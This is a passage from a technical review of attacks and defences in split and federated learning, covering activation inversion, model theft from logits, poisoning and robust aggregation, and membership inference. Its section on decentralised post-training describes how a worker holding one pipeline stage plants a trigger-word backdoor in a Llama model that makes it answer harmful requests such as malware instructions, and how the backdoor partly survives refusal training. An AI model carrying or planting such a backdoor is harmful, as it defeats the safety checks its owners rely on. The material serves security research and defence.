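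A U-shaped split keeps the labels with the client, but a server that owns the original model has a copy of the last layers. The server can run these layers on the activations before returning them to the client, and so read the predicted tokens. Fine-tuning usually changes the client's last layers too little to prevent this.

In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) combined this trick with an attack on the first layers to recover both a user's question and the model's answer at inference. The server first drafts the answer with the original last layers and the question with a small model trained on 50 similar texts. It then refines the draft in short stretches from the beginning, because later tokens can't influence earlier activations. On three Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and three data sets, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on a scale that combines success on questions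 and answers. A company that uses split inference to discuss an investment plan could therefore reveal both its question and the model's advice to the server.

### Training the client to leak

All these attackers know the client's layers, at least approximately. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that an active server doesn't need this knowledge, because it can control what the client's layers learn. It needs only public data of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces.

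The server trains three networks of its own. An encoder turns public images into activations, and a decoder learns to turn these back into images. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the encoder's activations from those that the client sends. The server then discards the real task. In place of the gradient of the agreed loss, it returns the gradient of

$$\log\big(1 - D(f_{\text{head}}(x))\big)$$

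The client applies this gradient as it would any other, and its layers gradually learn to produce activations that the discriminator classifies as the encoder's. The server can then use its decoder to reconstruct the client's images from these activations.

The reconstructions were accurate within about 1,000 training steps for handwritten digits and after about 3,000 for photographs of celebrities. Keeping more layers on the client slowed the attack slightly but hardly changed the final quality. The server could also reconstruct a digit that was missing from its public data. Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the decoder with a classifier to carry out a property inference attack, and the server inferred the gender of people in the clients' photographs with over 90% accuracy.

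Pasquini and colleagues point out that clients depend on the server to tell them how well the model performs, so it can keep them training indefinitely. The attack also works on U-shaped splits, but there the client computes the loss itself and should notice that the model isn't learning the task.

### Defences for activations

An early defence tries to make activations depend less on the input. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, had the client add a second term to the classification loss:

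$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{DCOR}(X, H) + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{loss}(y, \hat{y})$$

Distance correlation (DCOR) measures how strongly inputs $X$ and activations $H$ depend on each other. In one experiment it fell from 0.6 to 0.22 with a much smaller loss of accuracy. A decoder then trained on pairs of activations and images produced something close to an average face for photographs of faces.

The result applies only to that one decoder. Distance correlation is zero only if activations and inputs are statistically independent, in which case the server could not classify anything. At a distance correlation of 0.22, a better decoder might still recover a face. The defence fails against the active server of Pasquini and colleagues, because the server controls the other term of the loss and can scale up that term's gradient until it outweighs the client's penalty.

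Gu and colleagues instead penalise mutual information, which measures in bits how much a message reveals about the input. Their client passes each activation through a small network that adds random noise, and training lowers an upper bound on the information that gets through. Mutual information is a sounder quantity to minimise because no decoder can extract more information than the message contains. To stop an attacker from identifying tokens, though, the bound has to fall below the roughly 16 bits needed to single out a GPT-2 token, and lower still where the context makes the token easy to guess. Gu and colleagues support their defence with tests against known attacks, which don't establish that the bound is that low.

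*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why noise is harder to use as a defence with language models. In image classification, the server needs a separate decoder to reconstruct the image, and noise can disable the decoder while leaving the classifier usable. In language modelling, the labels are the text itself, so the network that predicts them is also the decoder. Noise strong enough to stop this network from recovering the text also prevents it from being trained, and any improvement in the model makes the attack more effective.

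This argument applies to models that learn to continue text, but the trade-off can be better for a classifier. *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) shapes the noise so that each token's representation resembles those of loosely related tokens, and adds more noise to unimportant words. When the task was to judge whether film reviews are positive, the success rate of inversion attacks fell to about 10%, and the model's performance dropped by 3.33%. But the paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know what kind of noise the client adds, which is risky once the method is public. An attacker who knew could train a decoder on noisy examples.

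Fan and colleagues also found that much random noise is wasted, because noise in some directions disturbs a reconstruction far more than equally large noise in others. They choose the direction that harms the reconstruction most while changing the server's output least. In a separate test, Politis and Pappas rounded activations to four bits, which left an attack little better than always guessing the most common token. However, that attack used only the linear map, without the search that corrects its mistakes.

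Jin and colleagues have the client alter the activation with a small secret network before sending it, then repair the server's reply with another. The server thus computes on representations that its own copy of the last layers can't decode. The protection lasts only as long as the first network stays secret. If the server knew some of the client's texts, perhaps because it had supplied them, it could fit a map from altered activations to tokens, much as Politis and Pappas did with 32 public documents. Jin and colleagues give each client or trusted group its own pair of networks, so one such leak need not expose the others.

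### Copying a model from its logits

Clients that share logits run their models on the same public inputs and send only the outputs, never anything computed directly from a private record. In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this as a form of data minimisation, in which clients share less and so should expose less. They show that a passive server can still copy a client's model without knowing the model's architecture or the client's private data.

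Such an attack is itself distillation, since the server trains a model of its own to imitate the client's answers on the public data. To get a better target than the latest answers, it combines the logits $z^t$ from the last few rounds and gives later rounds more weight:

$$\hat{z}^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, z^t \qquad\qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t$$

With $T_0 = 3$ after ten rounds, the weights are 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29, so the target is close to a plain average of four rounds. The server adjusts its copy to minimise the cross-entropy between the copy's predictions and this target.

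The table compares the accuracy of the client's model and the copy on the client's private test images. In the first column, the private data and the related public data are handwritten digits from different collections. In the other two columns, the private data are photographs of house numbers, and the unrelated public data are everyday pictures from CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet.

| Condition | Digits: client / copy | House numbers, CIFAR-10: client / copy | House numbers, TinyImageNet: client / copy |
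|---|---|---|---|
| Public images from the private data set | 83.4% / 83.8% | 71.1% / 71.3% | 71.1% / 72.1% |
| Public images from the other data set | 83.0% / 82.7% | 53.6% / 53.8% | 51.1% / 53.5% |
| Logits sent only once | 68.2% / 67.2% | 63.4% / 62.5% | 63.1% / 64.4% |
| Gaussian noise on the logits | 74.7% / 74.8% | 65.9% / 65.6% | 65.8% / 65.0% |
| Laplace noise on the logits | 75.7% / 75.5% | 65.2% / 67.6% | 65.1% / 68.4% |

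In nearly every case, the copy is about as accurate as the original. Wan and colleagues stress that this holds even if the public images are unrelated to the private ones. But the client's own model is then much less accurate, at only 51–54% on house numbers, so the server steals a poor model. Public data that resemble the private data help both the clients to learn and the server to copy their models.

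When the public images come from the private data set, combining logits from several rounds adds two to four percentage points of accuracy over using only the last round's. Repeated runs varied by about one point, so the gain is modest, and a much simpler attack would already be a serious problem. Wan and colleagues measured how often the copy was right, and a copy can match the original model's accuracy while making different mistakes.

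Model theft alone harms a client that wanted to keep its model private. Wan and colleagues add that the stolen copy could serve as a basis for membership inference and gradient inversion. Membership inference seems plausible if the copy shares the original's unusual confidence about its training records. Gradient inversion seems less plausible because it needs a gradient computed on private data, and no client sends one in this scheme.

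### Faces from pairs of logits

Logits can also reveal what a class looks like. *Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) attacks FedMD, a scheme for exchanging logits, and two of its variants, with face recognition as the task. The server has ordinary photographs of some people, but only less revealing ones of the people it targets, who are masked, much younger or blurred in them. The clients hold the clear, current photographs of those people.

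The attack exploits a difference in confidence. A client that has trained on someone's clear photographs will recognise that person with more certainty than a server that hasn't. The server trains its own model on the public data, then trains an inversion network that takes two sets of class probabilities for a public image, its own and the client's, and outputs the image. To get a picture of person $j$, it feeds the network the answers that a private photograph should produce. The client's probability for $j$ is 1, and the server's is

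$$p_j = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{J - 1 + e^{1/\alpha}}$$

where $J$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ sets how unsure the server's model should be. The server never sees the client's logits for a private photograph, so it has to invent them.

Takahashi and colleagues count an attack as successful if its result is more similar to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average for any other person or any average of public images. Against FedMD with ten clients, the attack succeeded for 74.5% of people in a data set with blurred faces, 63.5% with younger faces and 79% with masked faces. Against DS-FL, a variant whose public images have no labels, the rates were 62.5%, 15% and 15.5%.

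The server uses image software to remove masks or sharpen blurred photographs. When Takahashi and colleagues left out this software, the attack on FedMD with ten clients still succeeded for 66–77% of people, so the logits must contribute to the reconstructed faces. These show what a person typically looks like and are not copies of private photographs, but they still expose someone's face because each class contains one person.

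Takahashi and colleagues found that gradients leak more than logits on public data, which supports the case for sharing less. Exchanging logits seems to protect individual training images from exact reconstruction, but it does not keep the model private or hide what a class looks like.

### Perturbing the logits

Wan and colleagues propose a defence that adds noise to the logit of a single class. In each round, the client draws one random number, tries adding it to each class's logit in turn, and picks the class for which the change would most disturb the training of the server's copy. The client can't see that copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in.

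In their tests, this defence offered a better trade-off than ordinary noise. With the copy's accuracy held to 70% on handwritten digits, the clients lost about eight percentage points less accuracy than they did with Gaussian or Laplace noise. On house numbers, however, reducing the copy's accuracy to 61% lowered the clients' accuracy by about 12 points, to roughly 59%, so the copy was still at least as good as their own models.

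The noise also follows a simple pattern, because the client adds the same number to the same class for every public image in a round. A server that knew this could look for a class whose scores had shifted together since the previous round, or relative to other clients, and subtract the shift. Wan and colleagues tested their defence only against a server that uses the logits as received. Independent noise on every logit would be harder to remove, though the server could still average it out over several rounds, as the attack's target already does.

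## Altered updates, backdoors and robust aggregation

Noise on logits may protect a client from a prying server, but it doesn't protect clients from another client that sends false messages to damage or steer the joint model. Under plain averaging, a single client can move the result arbitrarily far. Servers can replace the average with more robust rules, which work well when there are few attackers and the honest clients hold similar data.

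### What the attacker wants and what it alters

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) classifies poisoning by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a chosen class or a few chosen examples. A backdoor affects only inputs with a trigger, which can be artificial, such as a letter F stamped on a picture, or natural, such as stripes in the background of a photograph of a car. Someone must add an artificial trigger to the input once the model is in use, whereas a natural one can occur in an unaltered input.

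Like a backdoor, mild untargeted poisoning can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may have no way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

The attacker can alter either the training data or the message the client sends. If the data is altered, the client's software still computes the update as usual, so the attacker doesn't have to break into it. The simplest way to alter the data is to change labels. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler method for factory inspection, in which a generator produces images of one class labelled as another. They report a success rate 83.97% higher than that of older attacks, while accuracy on the main task falls by less than 8.87%.

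An attacker who controls the client's software can skip the training and write any numbers into the update, including ones that altered data could never produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update directly could enter 1,000 instead.

### One attacker among ten clients

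Suppose ten clients send updates for a single weight. Nine honest clients send 0.1, and the attacker wants the average to be 1.0. It solves

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + a}{10} = 1.0$$

and sends $a$ = 9.1. It doesn't need to know the honest updates exactly. If it wrongly guessed that the others would send 0.12, it would send 8.92, and the average would still be 0.98.

One remedy is norm clipping, in which the server shrinks every update $\Delta$ that is longer than a limit $c$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

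$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

Another is to take the median, the middle value, instead of the mean.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (9 × 0.1 + 9.1) / 10 | 1.0 |
| Mean after clipping at 0.2 | (9 × 0.1 + 0.2) / 10 | 0.11 |
| Median | Middle of nine values of 0.1 and one of 9.1 | 0.1 |

Clipping limits the attacker's influence but does not remove it. If the attacker sends −0.2, which is within the limit, the average falls to 0.07. If four of the ten clients send −0.2, the average falls to −0.02, and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median is still 0.1 with four attackers, but with five it drops to −0.05, halfway between 0.1 and −0.2.

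### Rules that replace the average

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values separately for each of the millions of entries in an update, so the result may be a combination that no client sent. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry, discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. The share discarded at each end has to be at least as large as the share of attackers.

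Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards all others. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

These rules all require an honest majority. Krum tolerates $f$ attackers among $n$ clients only if $n$ is greater than $2f + 2$, so with ten clients it tolerates three. According to *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the rules also assume that clients hold similar amounts of similar data.

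A server with a small, clean data set of its own can do without the honest majority. In a scheme called FLTrust, it computes a reference update $g_0$ on this data and gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$S_i = \max\big(0,\; \cos(g_i, g_0)\big) \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

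The server ignores updates that point away from the reference and rescales the others to the reference's length. In the example with ten clients and a reference of 0.1, the attacker's update of 9.1 has the same direction as the reference, so the server keeps it but shrinks it to 0.1. The result depends on how well the reference data represent the clients' data. A server that has only adult patients' records might give too little weight to updates from a children's hospital.

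Norm clipping needs neither an honest majority nor reference data, though someone has to choose the clipping limit. It is also the first step of the usual differential-privacy method, which then adds noise that can further weaken poisoning. The other rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide from the server.

### Why small deviations get through

Honest clients send different updates because they train on different examples. A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate these differences, and attackers can exploit that tolerance by all shifting their updates slightly in the same direction. Baruch and co-authors demonstrated this in 2019 with the A Little Is Enough attack.

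Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious, and the honest clients' values for a single weight follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attackers all send the same value, slightly below $\mu$. If 16 of the 40 honest clients send lower values, the attackers' values take positions 17 to 26 in sorted order, so the median equals the attackers' value. On a bell curve, 40% of values lie more than about 0.25$\sigma$ below the mean, so ten attackers can shift the median by about that much. With 24 attackers, only two honest clients need to send lower values, and the shift grows to about 1.4$\sigma$.

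Krum does no better, because the distance between honest updates grows with the number of weights $d$. If the weights vary independently, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. An update that lies exactly $z\sigma$ from the mean in every weight has a squared distance of only about

$$(1 + z^2)\, d\sigma^2$$

from an honest one. For $z$ = 0.25 this is $1.06\,d\sigma^2$, so the malicious update looks more typical than any honest one. Identical copies from several attackers are also at distance zero from each other, which lowers their Krum scores further.

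Such small shifts can still do harm because, late in training, the average honest update is often small compared with the spread. A quarter of a standard deviation can then be enough to reverse it. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain, most robust rules guarantee only that the result is close to the true mean. If the true mean is 0.1 and the rule may be wrong by 0.15, the result can be −0.05, and the model gets worse. Honest deviations also tend to cancel out over many rounds, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every time.

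A server can respond by comparing rounds. Centred clipping, for example, limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's result. However, attackers can send honest updates in some rounds to gain trust and poisoned ones in others, a case that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider in *EnCAgg*. A rule that always removes a fixed number of updates then discards honest ones when few or no clients attack, and may miss malicious ones when all the attackers act in the same round.

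### Clients with unlike data

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model together and three of them treat a rare disease. For a weight that matters only for this disease, these three send an update of 1 and the other seven send 0. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0, as is a trimmed mean that discards three values at each end. With either the median or this trimmed mean, the model never learns about the disease, even though no hospital has attacked the model.

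Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how robust aggregation affects accuracy when there is no attacker, using small photographs (CIFAR-10) spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean each reached 86.6% accuracy, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum reached only 46.9%. Krum uses one client's update per round, and no single client is representative when the data is uneven.

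Differences between participants' data also make attacks easier, because honest updates then vary more and an attacker's update can deviate further without standing out. A stricter aggregation rule would limit the size of these attacks but exclude more honest participants with unusual data. The server can't easily distinguish these participants from attackers by their updates alone, since a hospital with unusual patients may send a more unusual update than a careful attacker.

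Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to keep more of the honest outliers. Their server reduces the updates to the two dimensions in which they differ most and looks for dense groups. It then generates artificial points at the edge of the honest group so that isolated honest updates nearby can join it. To identify the honest group, the server must know of at least two clients it can trust completely. A consortium might well have two such members, but the provider of a keyboard app can hardly be certain that any user's phone is trustworthy.

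### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, challenged the assumptions behind most of this research. Studies of untargeted attacks usually had 50 to 100 clients, 20–50% of them malicious. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would take 250 million phones.

To alter messages, an attacker would have to buy and unlock phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked ones or build its own. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and keep its code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with such access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the phones, but would probably control the server as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore considered it realistic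 for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients when altering data and 0.01% when altering messages. The table shows the model's accuracy with plain averaging at these levels.

| Data | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Altered messages, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
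| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is fair for altered data, but altered messages reduced accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on two of the three data sets, even though very few rounds can have included an attacker. If a server picks 50 clients at random and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

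The case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation rules, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against altered data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that altered data was ineffective in consortia of up to about a hundred organisations, even against plain averaging. They consider altered messages unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These reasons concern motive and opportunity, and they do little to limit the harm if an intruder does get in, since one compromised member in a consortium of three hospitals is a third of the clients.

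The argument also doesn't carry over to training runs that anyone can join, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can prevent one person from enrolling many fake clients. Avraham and colleagues' run had 330 contributor nodes, so 66 machines would have made up 20% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues also didn't test backdoors.

### Attacks and benchmarks since 2025

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and conditions. Up to 24 of the 50 clients were malicious, a far larger share than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Some attackers knew the honest clients' updates, while others had only their own data. The table covers the tests on handwritten digits with one gradient per round. It shows accuracy averaged over the untargeted attacks, and attack success averaged over the targeted attacks and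 backdoors. Without an attack, average accuracy was 96.9% when the clients had similar data and 93.7% when their data differed.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, unlike data | Targeted success, similar data | Targeted success, unlike data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
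| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Server reference data (FLTrust) | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The median protects accuracy well when clients have similar data, but accuracy drops by almost 40 percentage points when they don't. Only using the server's reference data keeps accuracy above 80% in both cases. Krum does poorly against untargeted attacks but stops most targeted ones when clients have similar data.

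Norm clipping had almost no effect on targeted attacks, so an operator worried about backdoors can't rely on it alone. A client that trains normally on altered data can send an update of ordinary length, which clipping leaves unchanged. This doesn't contradict the results of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tested clipping against untargeted attacks with few malicious clients.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients. When it rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by 35% under an attack that reverses the signs of the update and by 15% under one that sends random noise. Backdoor attacks barely changed accuracy at any share, but their success rate rose by 4–37%.

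The strongest attacks require malicious clients to share information in every round, which is a further obstacle for attackers. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) shows that they can attack without this coordination. Each malicious client knows only its own data and the models it receives from the server, and doesn't know which aggregation rule the server uses. It uses the changes in the joint model between rounds to estimate how much honest updates normally differ, then deviates from its own honest update by about that much. With 20% of clients malicious, the accuracy losses were as follows.

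| Rule | Digits: accuracy without attack | Digits: points lost | CIFAR-10: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-10: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 95.0% | 81.4 | 86.5% | 76.5 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 82.4% | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 80.4% | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| Server reference data (FLTrust) | 95.5% | 7.4 | 80.2% | 8.8 |

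FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. It was one of the best defences in the 2025 benchmark, with 94.4% average accuracy on digits when clients had similar data, yet it fails almost completely here. A defence's rank depends heavily on which attacks it is tested against. Rankings of attacks need the same caution. Mouri and colleagues say their attack beats the others in almost all cases, but an older attack that uses fake clients lowered accuracy by 38.2 points against the median on CIFAR-10.

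Malware that acts independently on each phone is more plausible than a network that has to coordinate in every round, so the study removes one practical objection to large-scale poisoning. But the attacker still needs a fifth of the clients, or 200 million phones for an app with a billion users.

Defences that use reference data on the server held up best in both studies. Mouri and colleagues object that they violate a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should not store client data. This seems too strict, as an operator could collect a small set of examples from volunteers or use public ones. Finding examples that resemble all the clients' data is harder, especially if the operator chose federated learning because nobody could assemble such a collection.

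### Altered logits

Clients that share predictions can poison them too. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that raises the score of the class its model ranks second and lowers all the others. The altered scores might then label a picture of a cat as a deer, which is a more believable mistake than labelling it as an aeroplane. These false scores distort the average that the other clients' models learn to imitate. The attacker trains its own model on the correct scores, so the model still learns to recognise cats and the attacker can keep choosing plausible errors.

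Raw logits have no upper limit, so a single client can dominate the average, as with the 9.1 in the example. If clients send probabilities instead, each score lies between 0 and 1, and one of ten clients can move the average by at most 0.1. The guarantees of robust rules also usually weaken as the number of entries grows, which favours predictions because they have far fewer entries than a model has weights. For this reason, Shejwalkar and colleagues list the exchange of predictions on public data among the defences against poisoning, although they found that it greatly reduces accuracy when many clients hold dissimilar data.

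### Pipelines, where there is nothing to average

Taking a median doesn't work for activations in a pipeline, because there is no set of comparable updates to take it from. Even workers that hold copies of the same stage process different text, so their activations legitimately differ. Having two workers do every calculation and comparing the results would catch errors, but the duplicate work would use half the computing power.

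SENTINEL, the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues developed, places trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. All activations and their gradients pass through them. A verifier doesn't repeat the calculation. It keeps a running average of what honest workers at that stage have sent,

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, \bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean activation in step $t$ and $\beta$, set to 0.9 in the tests, determines how slowly the average changes. The verifier uses four measures to compare each new message with this average, including the typical size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It sets the limits from the recent spread of honest messages. A worker that exceeds a limit a hundredfold is out at once, while smaller deviations lead to a ban after five violations. Later verifiers also learn that a batch is tainted, so that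 they don't blame honest workers further down the line.

SENTINEL depends on its memory of earlier steps. In a test where attackers sent outdated activations, it identified all of them without a false alarm. Without that memory, when the verifier compared messages only with the current average, 77% of its flags were wrong and training was badly disrupted.

Most tests used a language model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, divided into 16 stages of eight. Two workers in every stage were malicious. Training without an attack reached a final loss of 3.82. When the malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without checks and 3.81 with SENTINEL. In the largest test, a model with 4 billion weights trained on 176 workers reached a loss of 3.71 under attack, compared with 3.67 without one.

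Dolatabadi and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of attackers caught. Their introduction reports scores consistently above 90%, and their conclusion above 85%. Scores did exceed 90% for many individual attacks on the small model, but they were 87–90% for mixtures of attacks and only 79.6% for the 4-billion-weight model. In the test on that larger model, 95% of the accusations were correct, but nearly a third of the attackers went undetected.

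The verifiers also missed some attacks on gradients altogether. When attackers flipped the signs of 1–30% of the entries, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers, and the final loss rose from 3.82 to as high as 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the system, that undetected attackers can move the result only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. Training was far from collapse, but the rise in loss corresponds to a perplexity about 19% higher, which is enough to matter to the owner of a language model.

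SENTINEL requires trustworthy verifiers and trustworthy workers in the first and last stages. The first 1,000 steps must run with honest workers only, so that the running averages start from sound values. Attackers must also make up less than half of every stage. This condition always held in the tests because each group of eight had exactly two attackers. But if the same 32 attackers were scattered at random over the 128 places, at least one stage would have four or more of them in over 80% of runs. Larger groups per stage would reduce this risk.

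### A backdoor from a single stage

SENTINEL is designed to stop attackers from disrupting training and does not address backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) shows that a worker in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor, even though it sees neither the text nor the model's answers and can change only a fraction of the weights.

They split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small public language model, into four stages of four layers each and trained it further on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could not influence the training data or the other stages, but knew which public model the training started from and which of its layers the second stage held.

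The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making malware, and had another model judge whether the replies were safe. After training without an attack, 80% were safe, compared with 6% after the attack when the request contained the trigger word. The loss on financial conversations was almost the same with and without the attack, so an operator who monitored only the training task would have seen nothing unusual.

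Ersoy and colleagues also tested whether the model's owner could remove the backdoor by training the model to refuse harmful requests. After this training, the trigger still worked for just over 60% of harmful requests. The training therefore helps, but an owner who did it as a precaution and then checked the model without the trigger could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The test used one small model and gave the attacker sole control of its stage. In larger runs, several workers usually hold copies of each stage and average at least part of their weights, which should dilute one worker's changes and lets the operator apply a median or similar rule. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this and leave defences to future work. They assume that the attacker knows the starting model, which is realistic because projects that fine-tune a model on strangers' computers normally begin with a public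 one.

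## Membership inference and differential privacy

Norm clipping, one of the simpler defences against poisoning, is also part of differential privacy. The guarantee of differential privacy applies most directly to membership inference, where it limits how many training records an attacker can correctly identify at a given false positive rate.

### Signs that a model has seen a record

Training usually lowers a model's loss more on the records used for training than on similar records that were not. An attacker who has a record can run it through the model and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. A small gradient on the record is a similar sign, because the gradient tends to be small once the model fits the record well.

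An attacker who sees a client's update can also check whether it points in the direction of the record's gradient. Suppose the client averages the gradients $g_i$ of $B$ records, all about equally long, into an update $u$. The attacker computes the gradient $g_z$ of the record $z$ and then

$$\langle u, g_z\rangle = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \langle g_i, g_z\rangle$$

If $z$ is in the batch, its own term adds $\lVert g_z\rVert^2/B$. In a model with $d$ weights, unrelated gradients almost cancel, so all the other terms together add only about $\lVert g_z\rVert^2/\sqrt{Bd}$. The record's own term is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/B}$, or about 330 for 11 million weights and a batch of 100. The signal is much weaker in practice because real gradients are related. Two pictures of cats, for example, change many weights in the same direction.

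Clients usually train on the same records round after round, which gives the attacker a series of measurements. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) accordingly divides attacks into update-based and trend-based ones.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained an attack network to infer whether a record was in the training data from its loss, activations and gradients over several rounds. Against an image classifier, a passive server was right in 79.2% of cases and a client that saw only the combined model in 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

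An active attacker changes the weights before sending its update, to raise the loss on the record it is testing. If another client has the record, that client's training quickly lowers the loss again, which reveals that the record was used in training. This raised the accuracy to 76.7% when the attacker was a client and 82.1% when it was the server, or 87.3% if the server also isolated the victim from the other clients.

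Text models allow a simpler test, because an update shows which words occurred in the batch. Melis and colleagues guessed that a review was in the training data if all its words appeared in a single batch. This test never misses a member, but it produces more false positives with large batches because they contain more words. On reviews of doctors, 92% of its positive results were correct with batches of 32 and 62% with batches of 512.

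### Counting false accusations

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm a membership inference attack can do. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on data from 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents. An attack that is right 79.2% of the time, for members and non-members alike, would flag 792 members and 20,592 non-members, so fewer than 4% of the people it flagged would be members. An attack that flags only 12.6% of members but just 0.1% of non-members would flag 126 members and 99 non-members. It would miss most members, but more than half of the people it flagged would be members.

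Recent studies therefore report the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members an attack identifies, at a low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured seven attacks this way. Ten clients trained a ResNet-18 for 100 rounds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker had to distinguish 5,000 members from 10,000 non-members with at most ten false positives, an FPR of 0.1%.

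| Attack | What it tracks over the rounds | TPR, similar data | TPR, unlike data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | Loss | 10.8% | 49.9% |
| Avg-Cosine | Alignment of gradient and update | 6.0% | 57.4% |
| FedMIA-I | Loss, compared with other clients | 4.7% | 75.5% |
| FedMIA-II | Alignment, compared with other clients | 12.6% | 76.0% |
| FTA-L | How fast the loss changes | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| FTA-C | How fast the confidence changes | 0.0% | 4.5% |
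| SeqMIA | Several measures, read by a recurrent network | 11.8% | 63.8% |

The two FedMIA attacks use the other clients' models to estimate what is normal for a record that a client does not hold. When the clients' data differ, the attacks identify about three quarters of the members almost without error. Part of this increase probably comes from an easier task, because nine tenths of the non-members belonged to other clients. If the target held most of the photographs of one class, an attacker could identify many members by recognising the class. That would still be a leak in a real consortium, but it would reveal more about the kind of data the client holds than about which records it holds.

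### Inferring a property

Melis and colleagues inferred properties by teaching a classifier to recognise their effect on the gradient. Their attacker is an ordinary client that wants to know, for example, whether another client's photographs show people wearing sunglasses. In each round, the attacker

1. computes gradients of the current model on its own photographs, some batches with sunglasses and some without;
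2. trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart;
3. subtracts its own update from the change in the joint model, which leaves the other clients' contribution;
4. runs the classifier on this remainder.

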